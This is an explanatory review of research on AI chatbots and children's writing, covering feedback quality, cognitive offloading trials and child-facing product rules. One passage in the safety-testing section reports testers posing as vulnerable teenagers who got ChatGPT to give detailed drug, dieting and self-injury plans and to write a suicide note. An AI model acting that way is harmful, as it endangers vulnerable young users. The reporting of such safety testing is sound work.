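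In the composition course, the teacher's comments changed as the essays developed. On first drafts, 29% were about what the assignment required, 24% requested more detail and 27% were praise. On the next draft, the share pointing out mistakes rose from 11% to 24%, and on the final draft 85% of the comments were praise. At every stage, roughly half to two-thirds of the comments from Google's Gemini 2 Flash requested more detail, and none were praise. The most adaptable model, Mistral-24B, changed its use of three types of comment across both stages, while the teacher changed five. The teacher also reminded weaker students of the requirements more often than stronger ones (30% of comments against 18%), and none of the models did this to a significant extent.

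The composition course had a single instructor, and a model's feedback can differ from one instructor's without being worse. The praise in 85% of final comments may be kindness more than teaching. Still, a chatbot that always asks for more detail may be right each time but fail to address a pupil's other problems.

Coyne and colleagues tested how direct GPT-4o's feedback is. They gave it sentences by English learners, with each error marked and corrected, and asked it to write a comment for the learner. Four experienced English teachers rated the model's comments and human-written ones without knowing which were which. The model's comments averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and the human comments 4.4, and about 97% of each were factually correct. But humans gave hints in 41% of cases and GPT-4o in no more than 3%, even though the prompt encouraged hints and included examples.

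When the researchers made the model fill in templates based on human comments, the share of hints rose to 40%. But the average rating fell to 4.2 and the share of correct comments fell to 92%, largely because the templates did not cover every error.

These results are less reassuring than the ratings suggest. The model did not have to find the errors or work out the corrections, so the 97% is probably too high for a chatbot that reads a child's whole text. Even at 97%, if each pupil in a class of 30 got three comments, about three of the 90 would be wrong. The teachers also rated the comments highly despite the missing hints, which suggests that a general quality score does not measure how much a comment leaves for the learner to work out. Sørhaug noticed the same tendency in Norwegian classrooms, where chatbots often supplied replacement text along with the feedback they were asked for.

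### What pupils do with the comments

A good comment can help only if the pupil acts on it. In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 459 German upper secondary pupils who were learning English. Each pupil wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it, either with comments from GPT-3.5 or with no feedback. An automated scoring program measured the improvement.

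The pupils with feedback improved more, with an effect size of 0.19, which means that the average pupil with feedback did better than about 58% of those without it. The effects on motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34) were larger. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a paper on feedback quality that summarises the trial, reports that the largest effect, 1.19, was on how useful the pupils found the help. The pupils' opinion of the feedback therefore rose far more than the quality of their revisions, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a feedback tool works.

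Meyer discussed the trial's limits in *A Researcher’s View on Using AI to Become a Better Writer*, published by the American public broadcaster KQED. The trial compared AI feedback with no feedback, so it can't show how AI compares with a teacher. Pupils who had received feedback wrote no better than the others on a second essay, which was on a new topic. Meyer had told the model to leave out the opening praise because an earlier study had found that general praise left pupils thinking their work was already good enough. Teachers who saw the comments wanted the praise back, but the trial did not compare feedback with and without it.

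There is no comparable trial with primary pupils. *Is AI feedback true but useless?*, by No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, reports on the largest project, which involved nearly 9,000 Year 6 pupils (10 or 11 years old) in 211 English schools. The pupils wrote a story in response to a picture, received a mixture of human and AI feedback a couple of weeks later, and redrafted the story. Scores rose on average, with an effect size of about 0.2, but only 64% of the pupils improved and the rest did worse.

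The gain is close to Meyer's, but it is much weaker evidence. No group redrafted without feedback, and the stories might have improved on a second attempt anyway. In *How do you know your feedback is working?*, the company acknowledges that the project is not a gold-standard randomised trial. The project also cannot separate the effect of the AI's comments from that of the human ones.

Gok Acan and Liman Kaban, in *Human vs. Machine Feedback*, compared ChatGPT's feedback with a teacher's among 53 fifth-graders in Istanbul who wrote in English every week for six weeks. One class received the teacher's feedback and two received ChatGPT's, so any difference in results could come from differences between the classes.

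The question in No More Marking's title refers to a story told by the education researcher Dylan Wiliam. A pupil had been told to make his scientific investigations more systematic, and Wiliam asked what he would do differently. The pupil said he didn't know, and that he would have been systematic the first time if he had known how. Hints can fail in the same way. "Make your ending more exciting" leaves all the work to the child, but it doesn't help a child who doesn't know how. A useful hint gives the child somewhere to start, as the question about the brother with one shoe does.

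Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, analysed 655 writing tasks that teachers had set on a commercial platform, with 14,236 pupils in grades 1 to 12 (about 6 to 18 years old). About half of the pupils made no changes to their text after receiving AI feedback, and the share was similar in all grades. The pupils in Meyer's trial knew they were in a study and were told to revise, so the trial may show better results than AI feedback would produce in ordinary lessons.

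Pupils who do revise tend to choose the easy changes. *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026), an opinion article by two researchers in Jena, Germany, cites a study of high school pupils who acted on 86% of AI comments about surface matters such as grammar but only 32% of those about meaning. The researchers argue that the main problem is how teachers use the comments, since pupils ignored teachers' feedback long before AI. They propose that pupils revise alone with the AI's comments, discuss them with a partner and the class, and then revise again. In primary school a teacher would have to help, because the comments take some skill to read.

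No More Marking's *How do students redraft their writing?* describes how one teacher in the English redrafting project went through the AI reports with the whole class, had pairs discuss how to improve, and drew up a shared list of strategies. This is a sensible way to deal with comments that children might otherwise ignore, though no controlled study has tested whether it improves revision.

### Comments on how the text came about

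A teacher walking around the classroom sees a pupil get stuck, delete a sentence and start again, but a chatbot usually receives only the text that the pupil pastes in. Zafar, Minhas and colleagues (2025), in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, tried to give the model some of the missing information. Twenty undergraduates who were not native English speakers wrote a 20-minute essay in a program that logged their typing and deletions and saved the whole text every three minutes. Gemini received this record along with the final essay and commented on both. For example, it told one student that a burst of deleting showed them choosing between "competence" and "persistence" as the theme.

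Of the 18 students whose answers the researchers analysed, 15 said the feedback had found the central problems in their writing, and 13 thought it had understood why they made certain changes. But 10 were uneasy because it brought up mistakes they had already fixed. The researchers report that students preferred feedback that used their writing record, but every student received that version, so they had no other to compare it with. A November 2026 paper with the same opening title, *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, also examines how learners perceive such feedback. Neither paper shows that this feedback makes students better writers.

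Younger children's typing records would be harder to interpret. An undergraduate who pauses for ten seconds is probably thinking about the next point, while an eight-year-old may be looking for the letter k. Children who write by hand leave no typing record.

### Comments today or comments next week

Steiss and colleagues argue that fast feedback can be worth having even when it is worse than a teacher's, because feedback works better soon after the writing and a pupil can ask a chatbot for more of it at any time. A teacher who wrote to The Hechinger Report about the study calculated that spending 20 minutes on each of 120 pupils' essays would take 40 hours. Many teachers set less writing because of this workload, so without a chatbot pupils may write no essay and get no comments. Meyer's trial supports this part of the argument, because it compared AI feedback with no feedback and found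 a small gain.

The argument for AI feedback is weaker when it replaces a teacher's comments, because teachers also learn what to teach by reading drafts. If half the class's essays contain run-on sentences, a teacher who reads them can plan a lesson on the problem, but one who leaves the commenting to a chatbot may never notice it. Steiss and colleagues raise this objection and say that their study could not measure the loss.

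Software can recover part of this information. No More Marking's system, for instance, gives teachers a report on their pupils' writing as well as comments for the pupils. But such a report contains only what the software picked out, and GPT-4 Turbo's comments on Year 5 writing tended to focus on technical errors. A report might list a child's run-on sentences but not mention that the child, who usually writes two lines, has just written a page.

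A teacher can also use AI and still read the drafts. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 354 students in a university economics course received comments from teaching assistants. Some assistants saw AI suggestions that they could accept, edit or dismiss. Students of these assistants revised their essays better, and the gain was larger when assistants adopted more of the suggestions. The specialists in the Australian study were not sure this would save time, because someone would have to check every AI comment against the child's text.

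Steiss and colleagues suggest AI comments on early drafts and a teacher's comments on a later one. That seems reasonable for a sixteen-year-old, who can ignore a suggestion that makes no sense. With ten-year-olds, wrong comments would reach the child before any adult had seen them. The tutoring company in the Australian study had agreed that pupils would get no AI feedback without a teacher's involvement. That rule is safer for primary pupils, even if the comments arrive a day later.

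## A better text and a better writer

In Meyer's trial, AI comments improved the essay pupils were revising but not the next one they wrote. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (Chen, 2026) draws on an older distinction in educational psychology between what people achieve with a technology and what they retain when they no longer use it. For young writers, the test of what they retain is unaided writing, meaning writing done without AI.

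### Two marks for the same class

Imagine two classes of 13-year-olds who write an essay for homework every week from October to December. One class uses a chatbot however it likes, and the other uses no AI. Both classes write an essay by hand in school in September and again in January. The averages below are invented.

| Average mark out of 20 | Class with a chatbot | Class without |
|---|---|---|
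| Unaided essay, September | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Homework essays, October to December | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Unaided essay, January | 10.5 | 12.0 |

The chatbot class is four marks ahead on the homework, and a teacher who saw only those essays would think the tool was working. In January the same class is a mark and a half behind. Its pupils have gained half a mark since September, but the other class has gained two. When researchers report that AI harmed learning, they usually mean that pupils learned less than they would have without it, not that they got worse.

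Pupils who choose to use a chatbot may already find essays harder than those who don't, so researchers should decide at random who gets one. They should randomise individual pupils or dozens of classes, because if there are only two classes, one may simply have a better teacher. The final essay should be on a new topic, and its markers shouldn't know which pupils had the chatbot. Pupils should write it some weeks after the lessons, because a test on the same afternoon may pick up phrases they still remember and miss a gradual loss of skill.

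*Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* reports on a nine-week study of second-language writers. They wrote an unaided essay in week 1, drafted one essay a week with an LLM in weeks 2 to 5, and wrote unaided essays on new questions in weeks 6 and 9.

Many school studies assess only the writing pupils do with AI. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), secondary pupils learning English took a two-hour workshop that included practice in prompting, then wrote an article of up to 500 words using as much chatbot text as they liked. A mark for such an article measures what a pupil and a chatbot can produce together.

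### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a dictionary, to reduce the mental work of a task. Chen points out that it is often useful because it frees attention for harder things. The risk arises when the tool does what the person is trying to learn.

Chen separates offloading in writing into four layers. Writers can offload the surface, meaning grammar and wording, or the structure, meaning the outline and the order of the parts. They offload ideas when they take claims and examples from an AI tool, and reasoning when they let it work out why the evidence supports a claim or how to answer an objection.

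Suppose a twelve-year-old has to write an essay arguing that school should start later. To plan it, she has to think of reasons, notice that two of them are the same, drop one she can't support and decide which goes first. If a chatbot gives her an outline with three reasons, her essay will probably be better organised, but she will have done none of that planning. The next time she has to plan an essay in an exam, she will have had less practice than classmates who planned their own.

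Like spelling, making sentences takes up less of a writer's working memory with enough practice. She knows that pupils are tired and that tired people don't concentrate, but she still has to join the two ideas with "because" or "so" and keep the sentence grammatical to the end. If she accepts the chatbot's sentence, she may learn something from reading a good example, but she misses the practice of making one herself.

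This argument leaves open how large the loss is and whether there is one at all. A weak speller who leaves the spelling to a program may write more and think harder about the story, as children do when they dictate. A child who hands off one part of writing may practice another part more, or may just finish early. Only a test of unaided writing can show which has happened.

### The Turkish mathematics trial

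The clearest school test of the pattern comes from mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the pupils were in grades 9 to 11 (about 14 to 17 years old), in about fifty classes, and the trial took four 90-minute sessions.

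Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions meant to protect learning. According to KQED, it gave hints without giving the answer. A third group practised without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues found that the GPT Base pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the loss, but pupils who used it did only about as well on the test as those without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

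It is unclear how far this finding applies to writing, because a pupil can still revise an essay that a chatbot has drafted, but has nothing left to do once they have the answer to an equation. The test also took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial can't show whether the gap would have grown or closed over the following weeks.

Offloading may also affect how long people keep trying, which matters in a slow task like writing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?" On later problems without AI, the people who had AI earlier did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone.

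### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

Short trials can't show what happens when pupils use chatbots for homework for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (about 12 to 18 years old) in one county in central China over 30 months. The pupils chose their own tools, and about 80% had started using AI by June 2025. The researchers compared the change in pupils' marks after they started using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it.

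After six months, homework scores were 18% higher, and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores in the monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The loss reached 24% in the senior high school entrance exam and 18% in the university entrance exam, but only after about two years.

These losses are very large for education research, which is a reason for some caution. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the estimate is valid only if users and non-users would otherwise have followed the same trend. A pupil who loses interest in school may start using a chatbot and getting lower marks at about the same time. By the end, the pupils who had never used AI were also an unusual minority.

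But the homework records make offloading a more likely explanation. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and still got high scores. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results, and they had not been stronger pupils beforehand.

Exam scores fell by 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. These exams cover whole subjects, so they don't measure writing separately. Fewer pupils used AI for Chinese than for English, but this may not explain the smaller loss in Chinese, because use was equally low in the social science subjects, where scores fell by 27% on average.

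The OECD's PISA tests offer a much wider but weaker comparison. In 2025 they covered more than 760,000 students aged 15 in 91 countries and economies. Those who never or almost never used AI to draft texts for writing assignments scored 509 in science, against 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) describes this as scores falling where the machine wrote the essay, unless lessons taught pupils to check it. But the scores are for science, not writing, and PISA tested these pupils only once, so it shows a gap between groups rather than a fall in scores. Weaker pupils may also be the ones who most want a chatbot to write for them.

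### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of AI and essay writing tested adults. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the participants were mostly students from five universities around Boston, and they had 20 minutes to write each essay on a question from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each person wrote three essays over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

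The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different regions is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote what they had written minutes earlier. The researchers suggest that people who rely on AI build up a "cognitive debt".

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and their brain connectivity was weaker in some frequency bands. Those who had written alone now used ChatGPT, remembered more of their essays, and showed brain activity spread over areas similar to those of the search engine users. The second group's results suggest that ChatGPT may have a different effect on someone who has already thought a subject through.

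*Your Brain on ChatGPT* is thin evidence for that idea. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also note that people in the fourth session wrote on questions they had already seen, so familiarity could explain part of the change. The study contradicts itself on which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session. Lower brain connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation as well as less thinking.

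Kosmyna and colleagues call their results preliminary on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website. They add that they did not separate finding ideas from writing sentences, so the study can't show which part of the work mattered. A larger gap, which Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coach not crutch*, is that the study did not test writing skill without AI. The study is therefore weak support for the claim that chatbots make people worse writers.

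### Students and adults who wrote without AI afterwards

Chen's 2026 study did include such a test. For eight weeks, it followed 168 Chinese undergraduates learning to write academic essays in English. Two classes used no AI, and two could use ChatGPT for anything. In the other two, students could ask ChatGPT for questions, alternative outlines, weaknesses in their draft and help with wording, but not for paragraphs, a thesis or ready-made arguments, and they had to explain what they did with each suggestion. Markers who did not know which condition each essay came from scored the essays from 1 to 5.

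| Average writing score | Unaided essay at the start | Three course essays | Unaided essay in week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.22 | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| Limited AI | 3.25 | 3.83 | 3.88 |
| Unrestricted AI | 3.20 | 4.02 | 3.59 |

Students with unrestricted use wrote the best essays during the course but scored lowest once the AI was gone. They finished only 0.07 points below the students without AI, while the limited group outscored both by a larger margin. About 43% of the text in the unrestricted group's essays came from ChatGPT, against 19% in the limited group's, and the unrestricted students spent about nine minutes less actively drafting each essay. Weaker reasoning in the final essay was associated much more strongly with offloading ideas and reasoning than with offloading grammar.

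With only six classes, differences between them could account for some of this. The limited group may also have done better because it had to explain its decisions, apart from any effect of the restrictions.

Lira and colleagues found that adults can learn from AI that does the writing. In one experiment, 2,238 participants had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it to follow those principles. Others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

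The people who had practised with AI put in less effort and wrote better letters. The effect size was 0.38, so the average AI user did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, with 2,997 people, those who practised with AI wrote better unaided letters than those who received comments from professional editors, though the gap was smaller (0.20). In a final experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as those who practised with the tool, so people seem to have learned from the AI's example.

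This is strong evidence against the view that less effort always means less learning, but much weaker evidence about school essays. The participants were adults who could already write sentences and needed to learn only a few conventions, which one good example can show. They also gave up only about four minutes of practice, and a day later the people who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised. A pupil who hands over a year of homework to AI gives up far more practice.

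In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it with or without AI. Students with AI did better on unaided tests immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for those who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students with AI spent more of their time reading and less writing, which may be a good way to learn about a topic but a poor way to learn to write.

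### Trials of school writing

Few trials in schools have measured how well pupils write without AI as carefully as the adult experiments did. A 12-week trial by Soomro and colleagues randomly assigned 26 classes in eight public secondary schools, with 641 pupils, to lessons with an AI writing aid or to ordinary lessons. The AI classes made small to moderate gains in standardised English scores and in analytic writing, with larger gains among lower-achieving pupils. Soomro and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether pupils wrote the final test without the aid. If pupils had the aid, the gain is comparable to the homework marks in the invented table. If they did not, this is some of the best evidence of benefit in schools.

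In *AI-Assisted Writing Feedback for Enhancing Secondary Students’ Writing Skills*, 60 Turkish high school pupils learning English wrote several essays over eight weeks and received feedback from either an AI assistant or their teacher. The AI group improved more from the initial test to the final one. This result is encouraging, but the study was small, and the AI commented on texts that pupils had already written, so they still did most of the composing themselves.

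Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, don't fill the gap. ASCD, an American organisation for educators, describes a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 2,800 high school and college students. It found a medium-sized benefit from automated feedback, but it combined studies of revised drafts with studies of new tasks, and it dates from before schools had much experience with chatbots. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* is newer but leaves out schools. The literature review in *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* concludes that the positive findings come mainly from short studies of single tasks and surface features of language. Results become less consistent once researchers take the AI away.

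Better evidence is coming for other subjects. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research in schools, announced in *EEF launches three landmark studies* that it will run three randomised trials on cognitive offloading in 2027, none of them on writing. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 will use AI for mathematics homework, science revision or biology. Two of the trials include tests one to three weeks after pupils use the AI.

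### Drafting first

In her interview with KQED, Meyer argued that pupils would generally learn more if they wrote a first draft themselves and consulted AI only when revising. They would then practise planning, finding ideas and making sentences before getting any help, and would have their own draft to compare it with.

The rule fits what researchers know about practice, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. Her own trial introduced AI after the draft and had no comparison group that used it from the beginning. The result of the MIT study's fourth session is consistent with the rule, but only 18 people took part, and they switched tools weeks after writing their first essays. In one of Lira's experiments, participants rewrote a letter alone and got the AI the next day, while in another they had it from the start, and both groups learned. A direct test would give half the pupils a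 chatbot before the draft and half after it, then have everyone write a new essay alone some weeks later.

Drafting first also protects only some writing skills. A pupil who writes a rough draft and lets the chatbot improve it has practised planning and making sentences but not revising, which many pupils find hard. The rule probably works better when the AI comments on the draft instead of rewriting it.

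Seeing a good example before drafting might also help pupils. Meyer suggests that they could ask ChatGPT for a sample essay, study its arguments and sentences, and then write their own version. Lira's findings on learning from examples support this, at least for adults. Meyer thinks the method depends on how much effort pupils put into it.

Meyer is worried about giving these tools to very weak writers and to young children who don't yet have basic writing skills. She told KQED that it "could be detrimental to use these tools too early". Ying Xu, who studies how children learn with AI, warned in a 2023 webinar held by Children and Screens that relying on AI too early for tasks meant to build basic skills could hold back pupils in elementary and middle school.

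For weak writers in secondary school, the evidence so far is more hopeful than Meyer's worry suggests. Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026) gave 801 secondary pupils either AI feedback or prompts to assess their own text in *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*. Weaker writers gained more from the AI feedback, while stronger writers gained more from assessing themselves. Self-assessment prompts are of little use to pupils who can't see what is wrong with a paragraph. But these pupils could all write some kind of argument, and the experiment measured their writing with the feedback, not what they could do later without it.

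The worry is more persuasive for young children, because drafting first requires being able to produce a draft. A seven-year-old may need a whole lesson to write two lines. A chatbot has little to comment on in two lines and will tend to suggest what comes next. The child might do better to tell the story aloud to a classmate and then write one more line.

### What is known about children under 13

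Among the studies described here that clearly tested people without AI, the youngest participants were the Chinese seventh-graders, who were about 12 or 13. The other studies tested older teenagers, undergraduates or adults.

Studies of younger children do not show whether AI makes them better writers. Fan and colleagues measured only the stories made during their sessions, and they state that a study of lasting skill would have to follow the children over time. Liao's diary study had no comparison group, and Gok Acan and Liman Kaban compared two sources of feedback. In Ryland's *Glass-Box Feedback*, a school in Sydney gave Year 5 girls (about 10 or 11 years old) a feedback chatbot called Blue Bot for ten weeks, to see whether it could support revision without replacing their thinking. Ryland was studying her own teaching, and her study can show how the girls used the comments but not whether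 they became better writers than they would have been otherwise.

The closest thing to an unaided test with young children is a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues describe. Children made up stories with an AI system that asked them questions. Afterwards, the older children could apply what they had learned to new stories, but those aged 5 and 6 could not make up a new one. This may only mean that the task is hard at that age.

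The claim that chatbots damage young children's writing is therefore an extrapolation. It is reasonable, because younger children have more of the skill still to learn, and because lower secondary pupils in the Chinese study lost more than older ones. But the Chinese pupils used general chatbots for homework without supervision. A nine-year-old who uses a restricted chatbot for ten minutes in class may lose much less, or nothing.

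The evidence that chatbots make young children better writers is weaker than the evidence that they improve texts. The strongest findings of a benefit come from adults who could already spell and build sentences, and the findings from primary schools are about texts that children wrote with help. A company that sells a writing chatbot to primary schools should have to show that children who have used it write better on their own, and so far there is very little evidence that they do.

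A school can gather some evidence of its own by having pupils write a story by hand, on a new topic, every half term. The teacher can then see which children's homework is improving while their handwritten stories are not. Without a comparison group, though, the teacher can't tell what effect the chatbot has had.

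## Tools built for adults and used by children

One explanation for the exam losses in the Turkish and Chinese studies is that the pupils were using a product designed for adults. Developers tune general-purpose chatbots to satisfy adults, who mostly want finished work. A child who is learning to write needs practice, replies short and simple enough to follow, and protection from harmful material. If both claims are true, a chatbot on its default settings will serve the child badly.

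Michele Newman, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the university's news service, UW News (2024), that perhaps her most important finding was "how clearly these systems are not built for children".

Chatbots behave by default like tools built for adults, but the same model can give hints when instructed to, as GPT Tutor did in the Turkish trial. Schools already use search engines, which weren't made for children either, so being designed for adults doesn't make a tool unsuitable for schools.

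The claim about children's needs covers a wide range of ages. A seventeen-year-old can read adult prose, while a seven-year-old may not be able to read a chatbot's reply at all. Simpler replies give children better examples to learn from, but they are also easier to hand in as homework.

### Twelve children in Seattle

*I want it to talk like Darth Vader* (Newman, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the six workshops behind Newman's remark. Between February and May 2023, 12 children aged 7 to 13 used ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E 2 and some music tools to make stories, poems, pictures and songs. Five to eight adults worked with them in each 90-minute session.

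The children worked out what ChatGPT was by comparing it with things they already knew, such as Google, Siri and a calculator. One ten-year-old noticed that people put information into Google beforehand, whereas ChatGPT "makes up answers as it goes". Another mistakenly expected DALL·E to remember what her character Lisa looked like, as ChatGPT would have done. She was frustrated at having to describe Lisa again for every picture, until an adult explained the difference.

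The children also had trouble with the language. Several thought ChatGPT sounded "scientific". One asked about "dinosaur relationships", meaning friendships, and got information about herding. A group asked for a story in which Stephen Curry, a basketball player, wins the Super Bowl for Russia, and ChatGPT replied that the request contained factual errors. They got the story by asking for it "as a fanfic", a genre that allows such inventions, but a younger child might not have known the term.

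The paper's title comes from an eleven-year-old who was writing about Star Wars and wanted ChatGPT to talk like Darth Vader. ChatGPT could already do this, but he didn't know he could ask it to.

When a tool disappointed them, the children rephrased the request, added detail or gave up and tried another idea. They persisted longer with topics they cared about. A child who always changes an idea to suit the chatbot ends up writing the stories that it can easily produce. Newman told UW News that she sometimes worried about how quickly the children changed their ideas, although she added that dropping an idea can be part of creative work.

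When ChatGPT, which was built for adults, didn't seem to understand how two boys wanted to adapt *Back to the Future*, they wrote the story themselves and used DALL·E only for the pictures. They probably got more writing practice than if ChatGPT had understood them.

Some of these problems have since disappeared. Current chatbots can make and revise pictures within a single conversation, and they are much better at going along with an absurd premise. Children still have to guess what a tool can do, and its abilities change every few months. Newman and colleagues concluded that children need help from adults and peers to develop a working understanding of these tools. Their workshops had at least five adults for no more than 12 children, which few schools could match.

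### Reading level and mistakes

In *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, Murgia, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could write for younger readers. They gave it 12 questions about ancient Rome that teachers had written for Italian fourth-graders (aged 10 or 11), first as written and then with "explained to a fourth grader" added.

With those words, the answers were shorter, with shorter sentences and a narrower vocabulary. The researchers measured difficulty with the Flesch reading ease score, which falls as sentences get longer and words have more syllables. The average score in Italian rose from below 60, which counts as fairly difficult, to about 70. In English it reached about 75. But a score in the 70s suits readers of about 13 or 14, so the answers were still about three years too advanced.

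The researchers then asked 55 fourth-graders to rate the simplified answers with emoji faces. Most ratings fell between neutral and happy. One of the two answers they found easiest to read told a short Roman legend, which suggests that a familiar form helps as much as short words. The Flesch score doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't measure whether a child knows what the words refer to.

A current model would probably come closer to the requested level, but the child would still have to know that the level can be changed, or an adult would have to set it in advance. Long responses are a problem for older pupils too. Sørhaug thought one chatbot's story idea was too long for a thirteen-year-old to read and judge quickly, and another pupil in the same class told the chatbot, "Explain it more briefly."

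A model text for a ten-year-old should also resemble what a good ten-year-old writer could produce, and not only in reading level. Newman and colleagues cite research showing that language models trained on speech addressed to children differ from those trained on language for adults. General chatbots learn mainly from adult writing, so their imitation of a child may be closer to an adult's idea of how children write than to children's actual writing.

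Children also need to notice when a reply is wrong. Murgia and colleagues included three questions about Roman people and events that a teacher had made up, such as "King Tarquinius the Pisquano". For two of them, ChatGPT apparently treated the name as a typing error and answered a different question. For the third, it said it didn't recognise the event, then discussed one with a similar name. A pupil could easily have copied any of these answers into a history essay.

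The children in Newman's workshops were quicker to find fault, but mostly on subjects they knew well. If a chatbot could tell them nothing about the video game *Genshin Impact*, Newman said, they might conclude that they were smarter than it was. Children don't know ancient Rome that well, or the rules for capital letters, which GPT-4 Turbo sometimes got wrong in its comments on Australian ten-year-olds' writing. Chatbots now make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but that gives children less reason to check.

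### What safety tests measure

In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group tested ChatGPT by posing as vulnerable teenagers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. If asked, it would also write a teenager's suicide note to their parents.

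A test like this measures how a chatbot responds when someone steers it towards dangerous topics. It can't show how often pupils would come across such material while doing homework, though presumably they would see it much less often than the testers did. But some pupils do ask for it, and an ordinary filter for bad language would not have caught a well-written plan.

OpenAI now publishes its own safety tests for users under 18, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and goods that minors can't buy. These are the right subjects for a safety test, but none of them is about writing. A chatbot could pass all of these tests and still give a thirteen-year-old a finished essay in language too hard for her to read.

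In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated Gemini's versions for under-13s and for teenagers as high risk, and judged both to be essentially the adult product with safety features added. The rating is over a year old, and Google may have improved both versions since.

Filters can also get in the way of schoolwork. Some of Sørhaug's tenth-graders were analysing *The Hunger Games*, in which children are made to kill one another. A filter that blocked every mention of violence would have kept the chatbot from helping them, so a good filter has to consider what the pupil is doing.

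### Age rules and children's versions

Companies have answered the objection with age limits and separate versions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set a minimum age of 13, or higher where a country requires it, and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set the same minimum. The age of 13 comes from privacy law. In the United States, online services need a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13. Parents therefore can't use the age limit to judge when a child has written enough to benefit from a chatbot.

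OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for those aged 13 to 17 in August. It has stricter limits on sensitive content and does not imply that it has feelings. For schoolwork, it offers Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and gives help in steps. If a pupil seems to be taking a shortcut with an assignment, a reminder can direct them to Study Mode. Parents or teenagers can set "Study Hours", when Study Mode is on by default.

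OpenAI argues for this product by pointing out that many pupils have nobody at home who can help with homework. That is a good argument, because a guiding question may be better than no help. OpenAI also reports promising early gains in student performance from tools like Study Mode. But its examples come mostly from mathematics, where a hint is easy to tell from an answer. This is harder in writing, where a "step" might be a question about the pupil's opinion or the opening paragraph itself.

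The teenage version also depends on identifying which users are minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would identify accounts that probably belong to people under 18. According to ABC News, it uses clues such as the types of questions users ask, and OpenAI does not verify ages. A pupil mistaken for an adult gets the adult product, and even an eleven-year-old correctly identified as a minor gets a version designed for someone at least two years older.

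Google does let children under 13 use Gemini if a parent switches it on through Family Link, its parental control app. In April 2025, 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025) reported that Google had told parents their children would soon be able to use Gemini for homework help and stories. The children's version has extra filters, which Google admits are "not perfect", and it is meant to avoid claiming to be a person. Google suggests that children use it for clues and explanations when they are stuck on a book report, and for "help writing a story", but doesn't say how much of the story the child should write.

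| Product | Who may use it | Who switches it on | Main changes for young users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | 13 to 17 | Automatic, from stated or estimated age | Stricter content limits, Study Mode, homework reminders |
| Gemini with a supervised account | Under 13; not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | A parent | Extra content filters, some features unavailable |
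| Gemini with a school account | Any age | The school | Some features may be restricted for under-18s |

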